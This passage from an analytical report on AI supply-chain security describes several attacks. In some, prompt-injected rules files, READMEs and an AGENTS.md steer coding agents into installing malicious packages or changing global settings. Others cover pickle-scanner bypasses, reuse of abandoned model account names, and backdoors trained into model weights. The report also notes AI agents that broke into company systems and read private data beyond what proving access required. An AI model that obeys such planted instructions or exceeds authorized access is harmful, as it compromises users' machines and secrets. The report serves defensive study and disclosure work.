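The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the experiment. Some of that malware may have targeted human typos, since 54 of the 104 shared names are one character away from a real package. An attacker who can register such a name again would benefit because the models already suggest it.

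A researcher also registered an invented npm name and found that 237 repositories had downloaded the package, according to a summary of a CSO Online article on daily.dev, a news aggregator. This is good evidence that invented names get into real projects and that software then tries to install them. No attacker held the name, so the figure counts repositories that an attacker could have reached.

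The weakness created by invented package names is well measured, and exploiting it takes few resources, but the evidence of actual harm is weak. Some cases could have gone unnoticed, because a developer whose machine was infected might never learn that a model had invented the package's name.

### Steering an agent with a project's own documents

An attacker can tell a model which package to use instead of waiting for it to make a mistake. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* by adding text to rules files of the kind that developers share online. The text leads an agent to replace a real package, such as the mathematics library NumPy, with a similarly named one that the attacker controls. The attacker supplies the package's name, so the model isn't inventing it, despite the paper's title.

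Coding agents often overlook a short instruction in a long rules file, so the researchers automated the search for better wording. One model simulated a coding agent, then analysed why an instruction had failed and rewrote it. The program scored each version by whether the attacker's package appeared anywhere in the simulated agent's work, including its reasoning, which gave the search more feedback than checking only the finished code. The researchers tested the results on eight agent frameworks and 13 models, and report high success rates even against agents not used in the search. Existing detectors missed most of the malicious files or raised many false alarms.

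In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) gave agents projects with doctored setup documents and asked them to install everything each project needed. They tested seven models and four harnesses in nine combinations. The agents reliably caught obvious misspellings, such as "tranformers" for "transformers", but were less reliable when a name differed only in punctuation, such as "azurecore" for "azure-core".

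The agents did much worse when a correctly named package came from the wrong source. A project's README can tell the installer to look in an extra registry, and nearly all the agents followed such an instruction even when the registry was untrusted. Honest projects also give these instructions. More than 10,000 public lists of project requirements point to the extra registry of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, so an agent that refused every extra registry would often fail at its task. The poisoned skills that Qu and colleagues found most effective also exploited agents' tendency to follow such instructions.

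The harness mattered as much as the model. In one test, a model caught an untrusted registry on the local machine in all ten runs through one harness, but in only nine of 30 through another. When the registry was on an outside website, the model caught it in none of ten runs through the first harness and all ten through the second. A company therefore can't assume that a model that passed a safety test in one product will behave the same way in another.

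These demonstrations used test projects, so they don't show how often attackers plant such documents. But developers already make the mistakes that the agents copied. Bagmar and Saraf found "tdqm", a misspelling of the popular package "tqdm", in more than 960 public lists of requirements. Agents that install from those lists would repeat the error even if no attacker had edited them.

### PromptMink and the packages written for agents

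The security company ReversingLabs attributes the PromptMink campaign to Famous Chollima, a North Korean group. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes the campaign's two layers of packages. The bait packages offered working functions for cryptocurrency projects and contained no malicious code, but they listed a payload package that stole secrets among their many ordinary dependencies. Mastra's lookalike dependency worked similarly, but the attacker first had to take over an existing project.

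Because the bait and the payload were in separate packages, the attackers could keep the bait's reputation when someone discovered the payload. When npm removed one payload package on 7 October 2025, the attackers published the same code under a new name that day, then updated a bait package to use it. Early payloads searched the working folder for files that often hold passwords and keys. By March 2026, the malware could copy whole projects and install a key that let the attackers log in to the machine. ReversingLabs counted 60 packages and more than 300 versions over seven months.

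Pezo believes that AI agents were probably the real targets. The packages' documentation emphasized how well they did particular tasks, which could make an agent searching for a close match more likely to choose them. Attackers can also test their documentation on a model before publishing it, which they can't easily do with human victims.

ReversingLabs found two projects that used the bait. In January 2026, a bot called Zora wrote on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that one of the packages had a function it needed to create a cryptocurrency. In February, a commit that listed Claude Opus as co-author added the same package to an automated trading program. The payload ran inside the trading program, which gave the attackers a way to reach users' wallets. Pezo doesn't report that they stole any money.

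The February case is strong evidence that an agent helped bring malware into a real project. It is weaker evidence that Claude chose the package because of its documentation, since a co-author line doesn't show who made the choice. The developer may have found the package and asked Claude to add it. Zora's comment fits Pezo's theory better, though it is only the bot's own account of its choice. Two cases, with no count of human victims, can't establish Pezo's claim that the group's packages have fooled agents more successfully than humans.

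### The instruction file aimed at Codex

In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described an attack found on a customer's computer. Forever Security's software had stopped a coding agent from installing function-color, a known malicious npm package. The agent was following an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, where nobody remembered putting it.

The file was about 13 KB long and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. According to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools*, it contained instructions for Codex to change its settings for the whole computer, register an MCP server of the attacker's choosing and install the package. Those settings apply to every project, so every later Codex session would run the attacker's command.

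Codex follows such a file only in a trusted folder, and Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. The researchers built a web page that saved a file to Downloads without a click. The file could have arrived this way, but their demonstration doesn't establish that it did.

In the company's tests, Codex ran the attacker's program in more than 90% of attempts. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, notes that most of these attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator. The researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. The file's length and dull tone seem to have helped, since Codex refuses a short request to install the package. Claude Code was harder to fool. The researchers wrote a different file for it, which tried to redirect Claude Code's traffic and capture the user's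 login token rather than install a package. This attack worked about half the time.

This case is good evidence that someone has tried the attack outside a laboratory, but it doesn't show harm, because the company's software blocked the package before any code ran and nobody has reported a second victim. Forever Security also sells protection against this kind of attack, and its estimate of who is exposed is unclear. It says that about half of its customers run an agent in the Downloads folder, but elsewhere in the same post it describes that half as companies whose employees use these assistants at all.

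An assistant could ignore instruction files in the Downloads folder, which is unusual because websites can write to it. Forever Security is therefore too generous to OpenAI and Anthropic when it argues that they have nothing to patch because an agent is supposed to follow the instruction file in its folder.

### PolinRider and a disputed account of the agent's role

PolinRider, another campaign that researchers link to North Korea, has far more confirmed victims, but AI agents probably had little to do with it. In June 2026, *Post-mortem* (CodingEagles, 2026) described an infection on CodingEagles' own development machine. The source was tailwind-animator, an npm package that posed as a web animation helper. Malicious code then appeared in the configuration files of more than eight projects and ran whenever someone built one of them.

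CodingEagles blames prompt injection. It says the coding agent read instructions hidden in the package's files, then copied the malicious code into every project it could reach. The evidence is that the agent's output became garbled and mentioned files from unrelated projects, and that values produced by the malware appeared in its session records. But the post-mortem doesn't quote any injected instruction, and an agent that merely read infected files or build output could have left the same traces.

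Researchers who have studied the wider campaign describe a simpler mechanism that doesn't need an AI agent. OpenSourceMalware's *PolinRider Jumps the Fence to Go, Packagist, npm, PyPI*, by the researcher who named the campaign, reports that the malicious npm packages use install scripts to alter configuration files. Wiz also describes packages that add the malicious code themselves during installation or a build. The post-mortem states only that someone had installed tailwind-animator as a dependency, not that the agent chose it.

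By 9 July 2026, PolinRider had infected 4,367 repositories belonging to 2,152 owners, according to OpenSourceMalware's *PolinRider Confirmed Footprint Grows 6.5x Since March*. Most owners were individual developers. Many infections came through hijacked GitHub accounts, so these totals are strong evidence of harm from the campaign but not of harm from packages that agents were led to install.

The disagreement affects what a developer should do. CodingEagles recommends telling the agent to distrust text in installed packages, and warns that turning off install scripts doesn't stop this malware because it runs during the build. If OpenSourceMalware is right, turning off install scripts would stop at least some of the packages from altering a project, while a rule for the agent wouldn't stop code that runs without the agent.

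## Model files and the hubs that host them

Most coding assistants run their model on the vendor's servers, so users never handle the model itself. But developers also download open models, either to run an assistant privately or to build AI into their own products. They usually get these models from a hub, a website where anyone can publish them. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports that the best-known hub, Hugging Face, hosts more than 2.5 million models and has 13 million users.

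A downloaded model is a folder of files. The largest files hold the weights, the numbers learned in training. A configuration file describes the model's structure, so that a program can arrange the weights correctly. Some folders also contain Python code, for example to load a model with an unusual design. The weights are only numbers, but some formats for storing them also let a file contain commands, which run when a program loads it.

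### How a pickle file runs code

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects to a file, and PyTorch has long used it for models. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that these instructions can import almost any Python function on the machine and call it with inputs taken from the file. This lets pickle rebuild complicated objects, but it also lets an attacker add an instruction that runs a system command while the model loads. The model may then work normally, so the user has no reason to suspect anything.

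In September 2022, Hugging Face released safetensors, a safer format that stores the weights without any instructions to call functions. Many publishers have been slow to switch. Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month still contained pickle files in March 2025. Repositories that offered only pickle received more than 400 million downloads a month. The study's larger figure of 2.1 billion includes repositories that also offered safetensors, and the count doesn't show which file a program loaded.

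Since version 2.6, PyTorch's default loader has restricted pickle files to a short list of approved functions. However, one study found that 219 of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories (15.4%) contained a model that this loader would reject. Some software libraries switch the protection off so that their models will load.

PickleBall, the researchers' own loader, works out which functions a model needs from the source code of the library that made it. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their test and loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones. That is better than PyTorch's loader did, but users would still have a reason to switch off a tool that rejects a fifth of harmless models.

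### Code outside the weights

Safetensors protects only the weights file. Developers often load models with Transformers, Hugging Face's library, which is supposed to run a repository's own Python code only if the user allows it. In 2026, researchers disclosed two flaws that let a repository's code run even when the user had refused.

Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in HuggingFace transformers via config injection* describes CVE-2026-4372, in which a single entry in a model's configuration file could run an attacker's code without a warning if the user had installed an add-on package called "kernels". The flaw was present from 29 August 2025 until Hugging Face released a fix on 4 March 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) gives it a CVSS score of 7.8 and dates the public record to 24 May, 81 days after the fix. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes a similar flaw in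 the code for loading one type of model, LightGlue, where the repository could override the user's refusal to run its code.

An attacker can also ask the user to run a script. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated an OpenAI model and copied its description almost word for word. Its instructions were to run a loading script, which on Windows downloaded a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. A scan of the repository's files could have examined the script but not the malware, which was on an outside server.

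The fake model reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the model, 657 had names that looked automatically generated. Download counts are also easy to raise, as Meged's attack on Claude Code showed. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

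HiddenLayer also found a nearly identical script in six repositories under another account. Five had names containing "GGUF", a model format that doesn't use pickle. A developer who had learned only to avoid pickle files might have considered those five safe.

### How Hugging Face scans uploads

Hugging Face scans every file each time someone changes a repository, according to its *Malware Scanning* page. If a scanner marks a file as unsafe, Hugging Face shows users a warning and advises the owner to remove the file. An owner who uploaded malware on purpose will ignore that advice, and a program that downloads the model automatically may never show anyone the warning.

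One of the scanners is ClamAV, an ordinary antivirus program that doesn't detect pickle attacks. Hugging Face therefore also lists the functions each pickle file imports and highlights any that look suspicious. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* says this check is "not 100% foolproof". The hub also displays results from JFrog and Protect AI scanners. In October 2025, VirusTotal (2025) announced that it was connecting its analysis to the hub.

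Picklescan, an open-source program that Hugging Face relies on, compares a file's imports with a list of dangerous ones. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three ways around it, each with a CVSS score of 9.3:

- Picklescan judged a file's type by the ending of its name, while PyTorch looked at the contents. A misleading name made the scan fail, but PyTorch still loaded the file.
- An incorrect checksum, a number used to detect damaged files, stopped picklescan from reading an archive. PyTorch ignored the error.
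- Picklescan looked for the exact names of dangerous modules. If an attacker used a related part of the same module, it called the file "suspicious" instead of "dangerous".

JFrog reported the flaws on 29 June 2025, and picklescan's maintainer fixed them in version 0.0.31 on 2 September. In the first two cases, the scan ended in an error, so a company could have protected itself before the fix by rejecting every file its scanner failed to read.

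### Forbidden lists and approved lists

JFrog argues that a well-maintained list of forbidden functions is the best compromise, because a list of approved functions blocks too many harmless models. But a forbidden list can't include a method nobody has thought of. Pradhan and colleagues tested both approaches with three kinds of malicious model. One calls a little-known Python package that can run commands, another calls a file supplied alongside the model, and the third relies on a package that secretly replaces a trusted Python function with a malicious one.

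Researchers uploaded three kinds of malicious samples to Hugging Face. JFrog's scanner, Protect AI's scanner, ClamAV and VirusTotal missed all three. Hugging Face's import scan, which also uses a list of approved functions, marked the first two kinds as suspicious but missed the third, a replaced function, because the function's name was on the approved list. The researchers then ran five freely available tools on 3,000 malicious models and 3,000 popular, presumably harmless ones.

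| Tool | Method | Malicious models caught | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picklescan | List of forbidden functions | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | List of forbidden functions | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | List of approved functions | 3,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | List of approved functions | 2,039 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the model and records what it does | 2,681 | 0 |

The study's main result, that the replaced-function attack escaped detection 63% of the time, is an average across five very different tools, so a different selection would have changed it. Fickling's perfect detection is misleading because it also flagged 94% of the harmless models. Trail of Bits, which makes Fickling, reported much better results in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), where the tool caught every malicious file and accepted 99% of the clean ones. The two tests may have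 used different settings as well as different models. ModelTracer did best overall, but it has to load a suspicious model to examine it, so it needs an isolated machine.

The replaced-function attack is a limited threat because the victim must install the attacker's package before loading the model, and installing it already gives the attacker a way to run code, as it did with LiteLLM's users. Only 31 of the 3,000 most popular text-generation repositories had the usual file listing packages to install. The experiment is more useful as evidence that PyTorch's loader and Hugging Face's scan check a function's name but not whether the function is genuine.

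### How many malicious models researchers have found

Pradhan and colleagues cite a scan of about 760,000 Hugging Face models that found 91 malicious ones, or about one in 8,400. Another scan found 14 among 12,793, or about one in 900. The scans used different detectors and samples, so neither rate is a reliable estimate for the whole hub. Both rates also exclude any malicious models the detectors missed.

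Some models flagged as malicious may be harmless experiments. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that in 2024 JFrog flagged around 100 models on Hugging Face but said other security researchers might have uploaded some of them. About 20% of the flagged models opened a connection that could let an attacker control the user's machine. Malicious models seem to be rare on Hugging Face, but loading just one can infect a user's machine.

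### Claiming an abandoned account name

An attacker who broke into a hub could replace its models directly. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure in July 2026. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no evidence of tampering with public models.

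Replacing a model doesn't always require a break-in. Hugging Face identifies each model by its publisher's account name and the model's own name, and many programs use nothing else to find it. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, showed how an attacker could exploit this. They work for Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The attack has four steps:

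1. A publisher deletes its Hugging Face account.
2. Hugging Face makes the account name available again.
3. An attacker registers the name and uploads a malicious model with the same name as the old one.
4. Programs that still use the old name download the attacker's model.

When a publisher deletes its Hugging Face account, downloads of its models fail, so a developer may notice the problem before an attacker claims the account's name. Developers get no such warning if the publisher first transferred the model to another account, for instance after a merger. Programs keep working because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one. If the publisher then deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the redirect stops and programs receive the attacker's model without interruption.

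Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry both let customers choose Hugging Face models from a catalogue and run them in the cloud. Saraf and Balassiano found that both catalogues still offered models whose publishers had deleted their accounts. Vertex AI marked some of them as verified, but Google had checked only that the models would run on its service. The researchers claimed one abandoned account name from each catalogue and uploaded a model that would give them remote access to the machine running it, and both services fetched the replacement.

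On Google's service, the researchers reached a container with limited access. On Microsoft's, they gained the permissions of the service running the model, which an attacker could use as a foothold in a customer's cloud account. They removed the malicious code afterwards. They also found vulnerable names in Kaggle, Google's data science site, and in thousands of open-source projects on GitHub. They don't report any criminal use of the technique.

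Saraf and Balassiano told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now checks every day for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocks customers from deploying them. The daily check would miss a deleted account if an attacker re-registered it before the next check, and it protects only Google's customers. The researchers describe no similar change by Microsoft or Hugging Face, and wrote in September 2025 that the risk remained.

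Developers can protect themselves by requesting an exact version of a model as well as its name. An attacker who claims the name can't put different files under that version's identifier, so the program either gets the original files or downloads nothing. A company can also keep its own copy of the model to protect itself from later changes on the hub.

### Harmful behaviour trained into the weights

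A model can also cause harm without any malicious code in its files. An attacker can train a backdoor into it, so that it behaves normally until a particular word or situation appears in its input. A backdoored coding model might write sound code for most users but weaken the password check whenever a project mentions a certain company. The developer would then pass the weakness on to users of the software.

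A scanner that looks for code can't find a backdoor in a model's weights, because the weights file contains only numbers. Safetensors would store those numbers unchanged, and a signature would show only who had published them. A sandbox can contain malicious code that runs when a model loads, but it doesn't stop a developer from publishing a weak password check that the model wrote.

Chu describes two experimental projects on this threat. BackdoorLLM, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, tests eight kinds of backdoor, including one that hijacks the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. NeuroStrike, published in 2026, attacks individual neurons in models that have had safety training. Its attacks still worked after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training models to behave well. A company that downloads a compromised model therefore can't assume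 more safety training will repair it.

None of the malicious Hugging Face models described above is known to contain a backdoor. The attacks relied on code, either in the model file or in a script beside it. But the scans that found malicious models looked for code, so they don't show how common backdoors are. A backdoor would also be hard to recognise from its effects, since ordinary models sometimes write insecure code by mistake.

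## Reporting the flaws: disclosure, CVE records and disputed bugs

Outside researchers found most of the flaws described so far in genuine AI tools, and they usually told the makers privately first. A private report protects users only if the maker fixes the flaw and people running the old version learn they need to update.

### How coordinated disclosure works

Coordinated disclosure has six steps, though their order varies and makers sometimes skip one.

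| Step | What happens | What a user who must update gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | The researcher shows the maker how to reproduce the flaw | Nothing yet, but attackers don't get the details either |
| Triage | The maker repeats the attack, decides whether it is a flaw and rates its severity | A measure of how urgent the update will be |
| Fix | The maker releases a new version or changes its own servers | Protection, once the user has the new version |
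| Identifier | An authorised body assigns a CVE | A label that scanners can match with installed software |
| Advisory | The maker lists the affected versions, the fixed version and any workaround | A reason to update, and something to do in the meantime |
| Publication | The researcher explains the attack | Enough detail to look for past break-ins and judge the fix |

Researchers often set a deadline for a fix, because a maker that expects no publicity has little reason to hurry. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days. If the fix arrives in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing technical details, so that users can update.

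RyotaK waited longer than that, publishing 136 days after Anthropic fixed the permission check in its GitHub action. The related problems took several more rounds to fix, and during that time projects that had copied Anthropic's risky example workflow were still exposed. RyotaK reported that workflow on 17 January, 11 days before an attacker opened the first malicious issue at Cline, which had a similar configuration. A public warning in January might have helped other projects, though probably not Cline, which was already ignoring reports about its own workflow.

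Some makers release a fix long before they disclose the flaw. Hugging Face fixed one flaw in its Transformers library 81 days before the public CVE record appeared. During that time, an attacker could have found the flaw by comparing the old and new code, while users had no particular reason to update.

Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, describes dozens of flaws that the security company Alt Security found in software built around MCP. The software's makers had fixed the five flaws that Alt Security had identified publicly, but many of those it had reported privately were still unpatched in late November. Researchers normally name a flaw publicly only after the fix is out, so this difference doesn't show that publicity made the makers act.

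### Bounties without a public warning

Aonan Guan's Comment and Control attack used text on GitHub to make AI agents leak secrets. Anthropic, Google and GitHub all confirmed Guan's findings and paid a bounty, a reward for reporting a flaw.

| Company | Bounty | Assessment | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 | Critical, 9.4 out of 10 | Blocked one command and added a warning to its documentation |
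| Google | $1,337 | Confirmed | Added protective instructions to the agent's prompt |
| GitHub | $500 | A known limitation of the design | None |

Anthropic received the report in October 2025 and asked whether the attack could steal more sensitive data. Guan showed that it could. Anthropic then raised the severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid the bounty in November, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. GitHub first replied that it knew of the issue but couldn't reproduce it, then paid in March 2026.

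None of the three companies had assigned a CVE or published an advisory when Guan went public in April. Lyons (2026) reports in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that none of them answered questions about this. Guan told Lyons that some users had certainly pinned their workflows to a vulnerable version and "may never know they are vulnerable".

Pinning makes the missing advisories more serious. It protects a project from later tampering but also holds back security fixes, so maintainers need to be told when to update. A CVE would help, but not everyone would get an automatic alert, because GitHub's alerts have traditionally covered actions pinned to a version number, not to a commit.

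Anthropic warned users only in its documentation, which now states that the security-review action "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted pull requests. It also recommends a GitHub setting that makes a maintainer approve each run for outside contributors. For someone installing the action today, this advice is more useful than a CVE because it limits the damage whatever wording an attacker uses. But an advisory would reach people who installed the action a year ago and have little reason to reread the documentation.

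### Fixes that can't be complete

An advisory normally lists the version that removes the flaw. There may be no such version for prompt injection, because the model can still treat text from an untrusted source as an instruction after the update.

Guan told SecurityWeek that Anthropic had blocked the "ps" command, which lists running programs, instead of allowing only the tools that a security review needs. Guan expects the attack to work again with different wording, but did not attempt a full bypass of the fix. The prediction is reasonable, given how often RyotaK and Elad Meged got past Anthropic's later patches. Google's fix relies even more on the model, because it added instructions to the prompt but left the agent with the same tools. An attacker who can get the model to ignore those instructions can do as much damage as before.

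An advisory that said only "fixed in the latest version" would mislead people, because a company's scanner would mark the tool as safe and nobody would look at the workflow's permissions. A better advisory would describe the update as a partial fix and tell users which tools and secrets to remove.

The Next Web is only partly right when it argues that the industry has no established framework for disclosing flaws of this type, because they come from the model's behaviour and not from a mistake in the code. Some prompt injection flaws have CVEs. In 2025 Microsoft assigned one to EchoLeak, which let a malicious email extract data through Microsoft's Copilot assistant, even though the company had fixed it on its own servers and customers had nothing to install. Cursor's flaw involving Git hooks also has a CVE, although the attack needs the model to follow malicious instructions. The CVE system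 can evidently record these flaws, so the companies that handled Comment and Control could have used it.

### Who decides whether a flaw gets a CVE

The CVE Program authorises several hundred organisations to assign CVE identifiers, with each organisation covering a defined set of products. Google and Microsoft can assign them for their own software. GitHub can assign them for open-source projects hosted on its site if the maintainers ask.

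Having makers assign CVEs for their own products is efficient because they know those products best, but it lets them decide whether their own mistakes go on the public record. A researcher who disagrees can appeal within the CVE programme, and another authorised body may assign a CVE over the maker's objection. The record can then be labelled "disputed". This is better for users than having no record, because they learn both of the reported flaw and that the maker rejects the report. However, an appeal takes time, and the researcher's work on it is unpaid.

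AI companies have begun to take vulnerability disclosure more seriously. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic has hired Lindsey Cerkovnik, who previously led vulnerability coordination at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, as its head of vulnerability disclosure. Anthropic and Google have also published CVEs for several flaws in their coding agents. Most of these were errors in ordinary code, such as a check that approved too many websites, and each was fixed in a specific version. Comment and Control fitted this format less well, which may help explain why it got no CVE.

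### Disagreements over what counts as a bug

Makers of AI tools reject some vulnerability reports because they consider the behaviour intended. Anthropic gave this reason for rejecting OX Security's criticism of how MCP starts local servers, and the same argument has come up over Codex and Cursor.

In Meged's attack on Codex, one run planted a stranger's instructions in the rules file, and a later run followed them. Underhill lists Codex among three products with critical flaws. OpenAI treated the problem mainly as a configuration issue and changed its own workflow and documentation. PointGuard AI's headline about the research includes a CVE for Claude Code and another for Gemini CLI, but none for Codex.

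There is a fair case for OpenAI's approach. Codex is supposed to read the rules file, and a project can avoid the attack by giving each run a clean folder. No new version of Codex could remove the flaw without changing how rules files work. The case against it is that customers need a warning whether or not the cause is a bug in Codex. Witts reports that Meged attacked OpenAI's own repository in its default configuration, and if the people who built Codex arranged their workflow unsafely, many customers probably have too.

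OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rejected another report outright, in which Mindgard found that the companies' agents run changed project settings in a folder the user has already trusted.

The dispute over Cursor concerns stored credentials. The security company LayerX found that Cursor keeps API keys and login tokens in an ordinary database file on the developer's machine, where any installed extension can read them. An attacker could, for example, publish an extension that looks like a colour theme but copies the keys to an outside server. The extension would need no special permission, and the developer would see no warning. LayerX scores the flaw 8.2.

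Cursor replied that this is "the same trust boundary as any other local application". A malicious extension could also read SSH keys, source code and other programs' data, so protecting Cursor's database would not make the extension safe to install. As of 28 April 2026, Cursor had not changed how it stores keys.

Cursor is right that the keys are only part of the problem. LayerX wants Cursor to isolate extensions from stored credentials and to keep the keys in encrypted storage or the operating system's keychain. Moving the keys without isolating extensions might not help much, because an extension runs inside the editor and might be able to request the keys as if it were the editor.

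But Cursor assumes in its reply that users can judge which extensions to trust, and it gives them little help. They can't install an extension with fewer permissions. The people who received the altered Claude Code extension in October 2026 had chosen a well-known product from Cursor's own marketplace. Even if an extension can read many other files, a toolmaker can still make its own most valuable secrets harder to steal.

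### Documented risks and copied examples

In RyotaK's second attack on Anthropic's action, the setting that let anyone on GitHub start the agent was in the customers' own workflow files.

Anthropic could point to its documentation, which called the setting a significant security risk. A project that wants an agent to sort issues filed by strangers has to let strangers trigger it somehow. Anthropic can't edit its customers' repositories or know which customers have accepted the risk deliberately.

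RyotaK's reply is that people run the official example as written. Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues turned the setting on, with a comment that it was required if people without write access open issues. Anthropic used the same setting in its own Claude Code repository. RyotaK's attack also worked even with the limited permissions that the documentation recommended. The workflow also holds a key for Anthropic's service, which is worth stealing even if the agent can do nothing else.

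RyotaK has the better argument. A warning on a separate page can't make up for an example that doesn't follow it, particularly since the company's own engineers made the same choice. Customers still share some of the responsibility, because they could have read the warning.

Copies of the example are harder to repair, because correcting the original helps new users but leaves existing workflow files unchanged. Anthropic could protect projects using those files only by changing the action itself, and its changes did not automatically reach projects that had pinned an exact commit. An advisory could have named the setting so that maintainers could search their files for it. CVE records can describe insecure defaults in a product, but it is less clear whether an example file in the documentation counts as part of the product.

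### What researchers earn

Anthropic paid RyotaK $3,800 for the flaws and another $1,000 for bypassing its fixes. RyotaK argues that supply-chain security research is poorly rewarded considering how much damage the flaws could do, and expects more incidents unless that changes.

The payments also have little connection to severity. Anthropic scored RyotaK's flaws 7.8 and Guan's original finding 9.4, but paid 48 times as much for RyotaK's. Companies often set bounties by product as well as by score, and the security-review action may have counted as a minor product. Guan's attack worked on the agents of three large companies and earned three bounties totaling $1,937.

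RyotaK works for a company that sells security testing, and most other researchers in this field work for companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. A striking report brings in customers, so a researcher may gain more from publishing than from a bounty. This keeps research going when bounties are low, but it also encourages researchers to choose problems that make good headlines and to describe them dramatically. It gives them little reason to do tedious work such as checking whether a patch is complete. Anthropic's extra $1,000 for bypasses is a sensible step because it pays for that work.

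### A common system for AI flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and other researchers in AI, security and law, makes three proposals for reporting AI flaws, which include unsafe or biased output as well as security holes. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of conduct. AI companies would run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. A shared system would pass each report to every company the flaw may affect.

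Comment and Control illustrates why the third proposal matters. One technique worked against three companies' agents, but each company assessed it separately and reached a different conclusion. Guan thinks other agents that read outside text and hold secrets, including chat and email bots, probably have the same weakness. A shared system could have warned their makers before Guan published. But it would also spread details of unfixed flaws to more people, any of whom could leak them, so the organisation running it would need to choose recipients carefully.

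The proposals are voluntary. A standard form would record the versions, settings and permissions involved, so the two sides would be less likely to argue about different attacks, but it wouldn't settle whether trusting a folder means trusting its future contents.

### What European law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software sold in the EU, wherever the maker is based. As of December 2026, only part of it applies. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report two kinds of event to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

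| Event | First warning | Fuller report | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers are exploiting a flaw in the product | Within 24 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 14 days of a fix or workaround |
| A severe incident affects the product's security | Within 24 hours | Within 72 hours | Within a month of the fuller report |

The time starts when the maker becomes aware of the event. The maker must also tell affected users and, where necessary, explain how they can protect themselves.

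These duties would not have required anyone to announce Comment and Control, because the Act requires a report when a malicious actor exploits a flaw, not when a researcher demonstrates one. The duties can cover tampered releases, because an incident counts as severe if it can lead to malicious code running in the product or on users' systems. The attack on Cursor's marketplace, about seven weeks after the duties began, appears to fit that description. An attack like the one on Cline probably would too, but that one happened in February, before the duties applied.

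Most of the Act's other requirements begin on 11 December 2027. Makers will then need a policy on coordinated disclosure and a contact address for reports. Once a fix is available, they will have to publish a description of the flaw, its severity and the affected versions, though they may delay this for good reason. The requirement to publish should make silent fixes much rarer. It won't help where the maker denies that there is a flaw, and it doesn't apply to open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Services that run entirely online mostly fall under other EU rules.

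### Cathedral and the limits of permission

Breaking into a computer system is generally a crime even if the intruder means well. A disclosure programme gives researchers permission to test certain systems in certain ways, and often includes a promise not to sue. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent private lawsuits, so researchers still depend heavily on a company's rules.

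A dispute between Anthropic and Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, shows how those rules can become unclear. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that Cathedral was testing Anthropic under its authorised disclosure programme. Cathedral's AI agents got in through other companies' software that Anthropic used for sales, personnel and administration, and reached meeting transcripts, salary details and staff messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

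Anthropic confirmed in October 2026 that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of systems, but said Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of the Washington Post's story, adds that the systems held some business contacts and basic account records. Anthropic accused Cathedral of not fully following the programme's rules, not disclosing everything it had done and exaggerating the risk to national security. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to an absolute minimum.

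Cathedral and Anthropic also give different impressions of how hard the work was. Cathedral's headline figure is less than 12 hours. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Both statements can be true if the 12 hours cover only the successful route.

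Permission becomes doubtful with the switch to other companies' software. Anthropic can invite people to test its own systems, but it can't give permission to attack a supplier's servers, which may hold other customers' data. It is unclear whether Cathedral attacked any, because neither side has named the suppliers or the flaws. A tester should also limit how far they go after getting in. One harmless file is usually enough to prove access, and reading salary records and private messages proves little more. AI agents make this limit harder to keep, since they can open many files before a person reviews what they are doing.

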